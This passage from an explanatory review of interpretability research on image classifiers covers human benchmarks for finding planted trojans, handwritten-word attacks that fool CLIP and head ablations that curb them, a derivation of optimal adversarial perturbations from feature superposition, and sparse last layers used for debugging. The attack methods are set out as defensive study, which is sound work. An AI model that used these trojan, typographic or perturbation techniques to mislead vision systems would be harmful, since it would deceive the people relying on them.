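| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

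The best tools made natural-feature trojans fairly easy to find, even though the network responded less reliably to their triggers than to the others. This result is encouraging because natural-feature trojans are probably the most like real faults. The kinds of trojan can't be compared exactly, since participants chose among words for the natural features and among images for the rest.

None of the tools helped much with style trojans. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that it scored as high as 27% because the noise happened to look more like the right answer than like the alternatives. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a failed method appear to succeed, and a person with no list of options would presumably do worse.

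Showing people the pictures from all nine tools together did not help much either. They scored 49%, which was not significantly better than the 47% for the best single tool. For the strawberry, 69% of people who saw only the retrained generator's pictures were right, compared with 35% of those who saw all nine sets. More pictures also mean more misleading ones, and the participants had no way of knowing which tool to trust.

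The comparison between inner and output neurons is the most direct evidence on whether looking inside a network is worthwhile. With the CPPN method, pictures of the output neuron led to the right answer 37% of the time, and pictures of inner neurons only 24%. Casper and colleagues think this is because networks usually represent a trigger as a pattern across many neurons, while the inner neurons they visualised also respond to many irrelevant things. Visualising single neurons is only one way of using a network's internals, but here it worked less well than visualising the output alone.

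The test was in some ways easier than real debugging. Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and the tools were given the wrong answer to look for, whereas someone checking a new network would not know which of the 1,000 classes had a problem. But 12 trojans and one style of question are a narrow basis for dismissing a tool, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly a failure should count against one. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited other researchers to do better, calls such benchmarks a "basic sanity check".

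The researchers also tried to replace the human judges with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer never exceeded 21% for any tool, so they recommended human trials until automatic judges improve.

### What the competition added

The competition asked for a new method that would beat 49%, and for the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that an improved version of the retrained generator set a new record. People had now found every patch and natural-feature trojan in the original benchmark and the competition with the help of at least one method. The style trojans were still hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to represent a style clearly, or that people may be unable to recognise a style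 trigger when they see one.

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries found the spoon, but the entry that used SNAFUE found only that one. Only the improved generator from Yun and colleagues and Nicolson's TextCAVs found all four. TextCAVs converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then estimates how much a small step in that direction would raise the logit for a given class. This uses the classifier's internals more directly than the generator does. The output is a ranked list of words, which a person can read much faster than sets of strange pictures.

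Both entries that found every trigger compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the faulty network. The comparison filters out the many concepts that properly belong to a class, but an engineer looking for natural faults will rarely have a copy of the network without them. Nicolson's alternative is for an expert to go through the concepts and test hypotheses, which brings back much of the human judgement that the comparison had replaced.

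## Written words that fool CLIP, and the edit that followed

The classifiers in the previous attacks learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from images and their captions instead, and many later systems use it to process pictures. A written word in a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. Researchers later traced this behaviour to particular parts of the network and switched them off.

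### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training makes each picture's vector more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to the vectors for other captions.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* describes the calculation. CLIP compares the image vector I with each caption vector T, and the similarities serve as logits for a softmax:

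logit(c) = s × cos(I, T_c)

Here s is a fixed scale factor. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because CLIP has had no training on that particular list of classes.

A large scale factor turns small differences in similarity into confident answers. In an invented example with s = 100, a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the apple caption and 0.33 to the iPod caption. The logits are 30 and 33, so CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 95%.

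### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. They used feature visualisation, which can mislead, and dataset examples, the existing pictures that activate a neuron most. Many neurons responded to the same concept in several forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", as well as to other characters from the films and comics. Another responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

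These neurons did not account for everything CLIP could do. It could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found no San Francisco neuron. All the research used one fairly small version of CLIP, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance" neuron in CLIP that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". If CLIP uses this neuron as evidence for piggy banks, adding dollar signs to an image should make CLIP more likely to classify it as one. The researchers covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This attack uses the same reasoning as the one with the baseball and the shark, except that piggy banks and dollar signs look nothing alike.

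In the best-known example, the researchers attached a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP, which had classified the apple correctly without the paper, now classified it as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and pointed out that it needs only pen and paper.

The apple attack is weaker evidence than the poodle attack that studying neurons helped. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Someone who knew only that CLIP used text this way could have thought of labelling an apple without looking at any neurons, whereas the idea of putting dollar signs on the poodle came from what one neuron responded to.

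Later tests give a better idea of how often the attack works. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five openly available CLIP models on four sets of pictures that contained a misleading word. The models chose the written word for 31% to 53% of the pictures, depending on the model and the set. The largest model was no more resistant overall than the smallest.

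Written words can also make CLIP more accurate. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct class to each picture in CIFAR-10, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. He could still change CLIP's answer by altering the pixels imperceptibly, then change it back by adding another label.

### Does CLIP still recognise the apple?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, objected to the idea that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. CLIP has to pick one caption from a list, and none of the captions describes an apple with a note attached. It might represent both the apple and the note, and pick "iPod" only because it must give a single answer. Others then reported that better-written captions made the attack considerably less effective, which Shah took as evidence that CLIP does represent both.

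Experiments on CLIP's internals, described below, also support him, because they found information about both the object and the word in the same vector. But the attack is still harmful, because much of CLIP's usefulness comes from choosing among short labels, and someone who uses it that way still gets the wrong answer. The objection does change which repairs might work. If CLIP already represents the apple, an engineer only has to stop the word from overriding the object, without teaching CLIP anything new.

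### Finding where the word enters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) attempted such a repair without retraining. They worked on vision transformers, which, unlike InceptionV1, cut the picture into square patches and represent each patch by a vector, called a token. An additional token, usually called the class token, gathers information from the patches, and CLIP computes its image vector from this token.

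Components called attention heads gather information from across the picture into the summary token. Each head assigns a weight to every token, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a transformed version of the tokens' weighted average to the summary token. The weights therefore indicate where in the picture a head gets its information.

To find out where written words enter the summary token, Hufe and colleagues pasted the name of a wrong class onto each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on each layer's activations, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

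The probes' accuracy at identifying the object rose gradually from layer to layer. They identified the word poorly in the early layers, much better in the second half of the network, and more than 99% of the time by the last layer in every model. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after the other blocks, so Hufe and colleagues focused on attention heads.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so this did not prove that any head caused the mistakes. To find candidates, the researchers added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it:

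score = attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches

They summed this fraction over the photographs. If a head gives 0.40 of its weight to the summary token, 0.45 to the text and 0.15 to the rest of the picture, its score for that picture is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. In the smallest model, only a few heads had unusually high scores, all in the second half of the network. The word probes' accuracy began to rise quickly only after those heads.

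Dyslexify then chooses which heads to switch off:

1. It ranks all heads by their score and considers them in that order.
2. It sets a head's contribution to the summary token to zero and measures accuracy on pictures with and without misleading words.
3. It skips the head if removing it does not improve accuracy on the pictures with words. Otherwise, it adds the head to the set.
4. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

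The edit leaves the head's contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. In a separate test, Hufe and colleagues kept the selected heads in place but shifted their attention between the summary token and the patches. The attacks' effectiveness rose and fell with the heads' attention to the patches, which is good evidence that the heads carry information about the misleading word.

The heads also respond to text that was already in a picture. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to the patches when a picture contained writing. It also did this for some supposedly text-free photographs, which turned out to have watermarks or copyright tags.

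### What the edit costs

Hufe and colleagues tested five models, the largest with over a billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The blur columns show a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the writing and a program blurs it before CLIP receives the picture. The last columns show how often CLIP, given a picture of a word, picks that word from a short list.

| Model | Heads removed | Misleading word: before | After edit | With blur | No added word: before | After edit | Reading: before | After edit |
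|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

The edit raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 17 to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. After the edit, ViT-G was still about 14 points less accurate when a picture contained a misleading word. The edit also raised accuracy on photographs of real handwritten notes by 9 to 31 points, although two of the three sets have fewer than 200 pictures.

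Reading ability suffered much more. The two smallest models lost about half their accuracy at recognising words, and the others lost between a fifth and just over a quarter. Hufe and colleagues expected this, and advise against using the edited models for anything that benefits from reading. A model that sorts photographs of shop fronts, for example, might need to read the name on the sign. Most of this loss would not show up in the standard test on ordinary pictures, because recognising a dog or a teapot seldom requires reading.

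The trade-off is clearly worthwhile in some uses. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP trained to classify skin lesions. Adding text to one set of melanoma images reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit restored it to 81.4%. On another set, the edit recovered only about five of the 16 percentage points lost.

Blurring the text worked better than the edit for every model in the table and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points. It requires running a text detector on each picture, whereas the edit adds no computation after the initial search. Hufe and colleagues argue, correctly, that blurring reveals nothing about how the network works, but an engineer who only wants fewer mistakes would probably choose it if the extra computing time were acceptable.

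They did not test attacks designed to get around the edit. They say this is not feasible because nobody can optimise a written word using gradients. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs images with class labels because it measures accuracy after each removal. The group that measured the attack's success rate has developed two methods that choose heads without class labels. Both methods then make the chosen heads give all their attention to the summary token, so these heads carry nothing from the patches to that token.

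The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack* uses random directions in each head's output space. For a direction u, it estimates how much the head's output along u would change if the head paid slightly more attention to patch j:

aⱼ × (vⱼ · u − average)

Here aⱼ is the attention to the patch, vⱼ is the information the head would take from it, and the average is the head's current output along u. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive values and compare patches with text to patches without it. They average the result over many random directions and select heads that score well above the others in their layer. They have to paste in the text themselves to know where it is, but they don't need to know what else is in the picture.

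This takes less than a minute per model. Across the five models and four sets of attacks, the new method's accuracy averaged 6.1 points higher than Dyslexify's in the group's rerun. On ordinary pictures, the new method lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.2 for Dyslexify.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, instead train a sparse dictionary for each head, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. One version of the method then compares the pictures that activate each dictionary entry most strongly. An entry for Siamese cats responds to pictures that resemble one another, while an entry for writing responds to product labels, book covers and street signs. Heads whose entries each respond to dissimilar pictures are therefore likely to process text. This version needs no class labels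 or pasted words.

The edit lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of one point, but by 3.3 points on the largest model. Switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

In the dictionary paper, Liu and colleagues claim that Dyslexify's search becomes noisier as models get deeper, because a head can look at text without passing on anything about it. Their results partly support this. On RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 attacks, the version based on dissimilar pictures did 2 to 3 points worse than Dyslexify on the two smallest models but 7 to 9 points better on the three largest.

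However, their own ranking of heads also gets worse. Its correlation with the measured effect of removing each head was 0.71 in ViT-B and 0.40 in the deeper ViT-H. They did not test Dyslexify's attention score this way, so it is unclear which ranking deteriorates faster. Dyslexify also checks that removing a head helps before adding it to the set, so a head that attends to text without passing it on should do little harm, although it could count towards the ten consecutive skips that end the search.

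The dictionaries may not be necessary for the defence. On RTA-100, the method with random directions averaged 71.7% and the two versions with dictionaries averaged 69.9% and 70.8%. Liu and colleagues also found that a simple gradient measure that uses no dictionary ranked heads about as well. The dictionaries do let researchers see what a head responds to and find the relevant heads without pasting in text.

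Choosing the right heads matters. The researchers switched off 20 random sets of heads in each model, each set as large as the one their method had selected. In the largest model, the average random set lowered accuracy under attack by 3.7 points and accuracy on ordinary pictures by 8.9 points, while the selected heads raised accuracy under attack by 12.8 points. The best random set did almost as well as the selected heads under attack, with a gain of 12.6 points.

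None of this separates misleading text from useful text. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letters, the ranking of heads in ViT-B hardly changed, so these heads seem to respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. The researchers expect their edit to reduce the model's ability to read as well, but have not measured by how much.

### How far the repair reaches

Hufe and colleagues note that text can still reach many chat systems that accept images after their edit, because these systems use the patch tokens as well as, or instead of, the summary token. The label-free methods switch off the chosen heads for every token to prevent this, but the benefit is small. Liu and colleagues used random directions to improve accuracy on questions about attacked pictures by 1 to 2 points in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models, and by almost nothing in InternVL3.5. In a test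 with the dictionary method, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as removing the chosen ones on the easy and medium questions.

CLIP is a strong case for the usefulness of interpretability in one respect, because researchers predicted an error from a neuron, and others found a small set of heads whose removal made a related error less common, in models that people use. The edit did not build on the neurons, though, and much of its success came from choosing a behaviour that is easy to test. A researcher can paste a word anywhere in a picture, knows exactly which patches contain it, and can produce thousands of test images automatically. Goh and colleagues also found a terrorism neuron in CLIP that responds to pictures of the Middle East. That association has no particular location in a picture, so a researcher can't measure a head's attention to it, and it is much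 harder to say which answers a repaired model should give.

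## Predicting small perturbations from overlapping features

People can easily see a pasted baseball or a written word, and can often guess why it misleads a network. Perturbations too small to notice are harder to explain because they usually look like noise. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that this noise has a structure that comes from superposition, the overlap of features within a layer. If they are right, someone who knows how the features overlap should be able to predict the perturbation before a computer search finds it.

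### How one feature leaks into another

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea with a very small network. The network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a weight matrix W, then uses the transpose Wᵀ to recover the list. The output is WᵀWx, leaving aside a constant and the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so the first output depends only on the first feature. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each ε is a small overlap with another feature.

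These overlaps do little harm on ordinary data, because most features are zero most of the time. But an attacker can change many features at once. For example, if 100 other features each overlap with the first by 0.1, moving each of them by 0.02 in the right direction changes the first output by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, even though the first feature itself has not changed.

Elhage and colleagues tested attacks that changed the input by at most 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

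### Deriving the best perturbation

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each class has its own inputs, and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recalculate the right answer after a perturbation and check whether the network made a mistake or the right answer changed.

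The network has an encoder matrix E, which turns the input x into a shorter vector h = Ex. Each class c has a vector w_c, and its logit is w_c · h. Suppose an attacker wants the network to answer b instead of a. The difference between the two logits is

z_b − z_a = (w_b − w_a) · Ex

Adding a perturbation δ to the input increases this difference by

(w_b − w_a) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

The right-hand side is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector. Among all perturbations of the same length, the one that points in the same direction as that vector gives the largest dot product. The best perturbation of length r is therefore

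δ = r × Eᵀ(w_b − w_a) / ‖Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)‖

Subtracting class a's vector from class b's gives the hidden-layer direction that favours b over a, and multiplying this direction by the encoder's transpose gives the change to each input. An input changes a lot if its own hidden-layer direction lines up with this one, and doesn't change if the two are perpendicular.

Suppose four classes, A to D, have one input each and share two dimensions, with their vectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The encoder uses the same directions, so increasing A's input lowers C's output and vice versa, and the same is true of B and D. The formula for changing the answer from A to B gives a perturbation proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1). The table shows the effect of changing each input by 0.04.

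| Class | Direction | Input before | Input after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B | 90° | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 180° | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| D | 270° | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.40 | −0.48 |

The network's answer changes from A to B, although A still has the largest input and is still correct. Half of the effect comes from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. The network's answer flips once the change exceeds 0.025 per input, but A remains correct until the change reaches 0.05, when B's input catches up with A's, so any flip between those two sizes is a mistake.

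With four dimensions, each class could have a direction perpendicular to the others, and each logit would equal its input. The same perturbation would give logits of 0.56 for A and 0.54 for B, so the network would still output A. It would output B only if B's input were larger than A's, in which case B would be the right answer.

The overlapping network can also make this mistake without an attacker. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0) gives logits of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. Such inputs are rare in training because most entries are zero, and the networks in the experiments were over 95% accurate.

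### How well the formula matched real attacks

Stevinson and colleagues found attacks using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the size limit. The average cosine similarity between these attacks and the formula's predictions was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0.

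This match is weaker evidence than it seems because, in a linear network, the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A search that follows gradients should find something close to it whether or not any features overlap. Attacks without access to the exact gradient are a better test. With 90 classes, a method that estimates the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.79, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, scored 0.55.

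In the control experiments, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned perpendicular class vectors, which don't overlap, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight, though some of that fall may be because a task with eight classes is harder. In another experiment, the researchers kept one class vector perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

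The theory also gives a reason why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's hidden directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the best perturbation stays the same. But rearranging the directions can make the attack fail. If C and D swap places in the four-class example, the changes to C and D cancel the changes to A and B, and the perturbed input gives A and B the same logits as before the attack, 0.50 and 0.40.

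Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs came in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class was linked to its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the cosine similarities, because one network's gradient is not enough to tell whether an attack will work on another network.

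### Tests on image networks

An image network has many nonlinear layers, so no single matrix links its pixels to its class vectors. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits, using CIFAR-10 and other sets of small photographs. They tested whether overlap between the class vectors predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, a perturbation that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

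For each attack, they calculated the dot product of every class vector with the difference between the target's vector and the original class's. They compared these with a gradient-based estimate of how much the perturbation changed each logit. They left out the target and original classes, for which the two measures would have agreed automatically. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the added layer had two dimensions, 0.59 when it had five and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

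They also trained transformers without the added layer. These had 384 dimensions for ten classes, but strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the network use far fewer. As they increased the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlap between class vectors therefore predicted little at 0.1, the penalty they used in their other experiments.

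The correlations describe what an attack does, but they don't explain why the network is vulnerable to it. An attack that moves the hidden vector towards the target also affects any class whose vector overlaps with the target's. When the vectors hardly overlap, the attack has few side effects to predict, so the correlation falls.

In one of the paper's controls, removing most of the overlap between class vectors in the last layer barely protected the network from attack. As the added layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs improved with width. With little overlap left in the last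 layer, the attacks may have exploited overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or something else.

### Does resistance to attack reduce overlap?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and vice versa. They used a toy network like Elhage and colleagues', with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. When features were active less often, superposition increased and the network generally became more vulnerable.

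Adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data, made the networks more resistant and also reduced the number of features per dimension. On average, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the resistant ones.

Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. It dropped temporarily when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained networks were often more resistant than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which fits the transfer results.

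In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether resistance to attacks affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change the superposition in a real network directly. They took versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those networks have less superposition, and say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. But resistant networks may have simpler activations, which vary in fewer directions and would be easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

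Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary photograph activated about 126 and a PGD attack about 351. The theory predicts this increase, but a weaker one-step attack activated only 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured each dictionary entry's share p of the total activation and calculated an effective number of features:

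F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four entries have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one entry has half of the activation and two others have a quarter each, F is about 2.8. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in two-class classifiers and reduced it by up to 60% in ten-class classifiers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. The rise was larger in wider networks and vanished at a quarter of the normal width. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is short.

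These results may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's. Their ResNet18 distinguished 1,000 ImageNet classes, which should leave it less spare capacity than the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would. The two groups also measured different things, and neither measured overlap itself. A network could in principle represent more features and still be harder to attack, if those features were better arranged. But Bereska and colleagues' results count against the simple version of the theory, in which a network becomes resistant to attack by reducing superposition.

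### Is superposition the main cause?

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. Their toy experiments support this well. Gorton and Lewis go further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause of this vulnerability. They argue that it could explain why attacks look like noise, why they transfer between networks, and why adversarial training makes networks both less accurate and easier to interpret. But explaining known facts is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, and some of these facts have other explanations.

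*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the best-known rival explanation. As Stevinson and colleagues describe it, networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can destroy. The vulnerability would then come from the data, and even a network with no overlapping features could learn such patterns.

The main evidence for this view is an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong class the network had predicted. A network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the perturbations must have contained something useful. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations could have contained mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. This is possible, but the experiment does not favour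 their explanation over the original one.

Stevinson and colleagues' toy task does separate fragile patterns from overlapping features. Each input is real evidence for its class, so the task contains no fragile patterns. Adversarial examples still appear when the classes have to share dimensions, so fragile patterns aren't necessary for them either.

The two explanations may also work together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented fragile patterns. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, leaving fewer features to pack into 20 dimensions. Ordinary training dropped none in two of those settings. But the setup made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times larger, so failing to reconstruct a weak one added about 900 times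 less squared error, and the attacks were large enough to overwhelm the weak ones.

On this evidence, superposition is a cause of adversarial examples in small networks and plausibly contributes to them in larger ones. To establish it as the main cause, researchers would need to show that large networks become much harder to fool when their features overlap less.

### Why nobody has run that test on a large network

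Overlap is probably common in large networks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model, produces logits for more than 128,000 tokens from only 4,096 dimensions, so the token directions cannot all be perpendicular. They expect overlap to persist as models grow, because larger models also represent more concepts.

It is hard to change the overlap between features without changing anything else about the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the strongest control in Stevinson and colleagues' work adds dimensions, which also gives the network more capacity. The survey leaves open whether anyone can reduce overlap at fixed capacity while making the network more resistant to attack and preserving its performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest limiting superposition through the network's architecture and then measuring resistance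 to attack, but they have not tried it.

Measuring the overlap is also hard, because nobody has a list of the features a large network uses. Sparse autoencoders provide only an approximate list, which can change with dictionary size and training details. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure to compare networks, not to count features. In the toy task, researchers can recalculate the right answer for a perturbed input, but with a photograph they have to assume that the perturbation did not change what it shows.

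In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study attacks on a version of CLIP. They replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether the attacks still worked. In three of the four layers they tested, CLIP recovered the right answer for no more than 2% of attacked images, so the autoencoder's dictionary entries preserved most attacks. In the last layer it recovered the right answer for 11%, but the reconstruction also made CLIP wrong on 14% of the ordinary images it had previously classified correctly. Researchers may therefore be able to trace an attack through these entries, but to predict one, they would also need to know how the entries interfere from layer to layer.

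## Deleting the features a person judges irrelevant

Changing what a network relies on may take less knowledge than predicting an attack on it. Given a readable list of the features behind an answer, a person can delete the ones they judge irrelevant. Researchers have tried this on image and text classifiers and on an agent that plays a video game.

### A final layer short enough to read

In a classifier's last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the last layer has about two million weights, too many to read. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) refitted only the last layer of trained networks, with a penalty that leaves most of its weights at zero.

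Statisticians call this method the elastic net. For N examples with features X and correct outputs y, its simplest version finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)]

The first term is the prediction error, or its equivalent for probabilities in a classifier. The number λ sets how heavily weights are penalized relative to errors, and α divides that penalty between the weights' absolute values and their squares. The penalty on absolute values removes features. It grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a feature gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. The penalty on squares is almost zero for a tiny weight, so it shrinks weights without removing them. It also makes closely correlated features enter the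 layer together.

Wong and colleagues fitted layers for a range of λ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show accuracy when each layer uses only its most heavily weighted features (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Ordinary layer | Sparse layer | Ordinary, top features | Sparse, top features |
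|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for nearly full accuracy. The places classifier lost almost six points, while the insult classifier gained more than four. The last two columns matter more to someone who wants to read the layer. In the text classifiers, the ordinary layer's five strongest features did little or no better than guessing, so a person who read only those would learn almost nothing about how the network classifies text.

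To test whether people could use the features to predict the network's behaviour, the researchers showed crowd workers five features of an unnamed class, with their weights. The workers picked which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing. This network's sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a reasonable sample. The network was adversarially trained, which makes feature visualisations easier to read, so people might do worse with a normally trained network.

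### What the short lists revealed

The text classifier Toxic-BERT was already known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. This bias was clearly visible in its sparse layer, where such words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. Other researchers had trained a second model, Debiased-BERT, to remove the problem. Its sparse layer had the opposite fault, with identity words making up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment.

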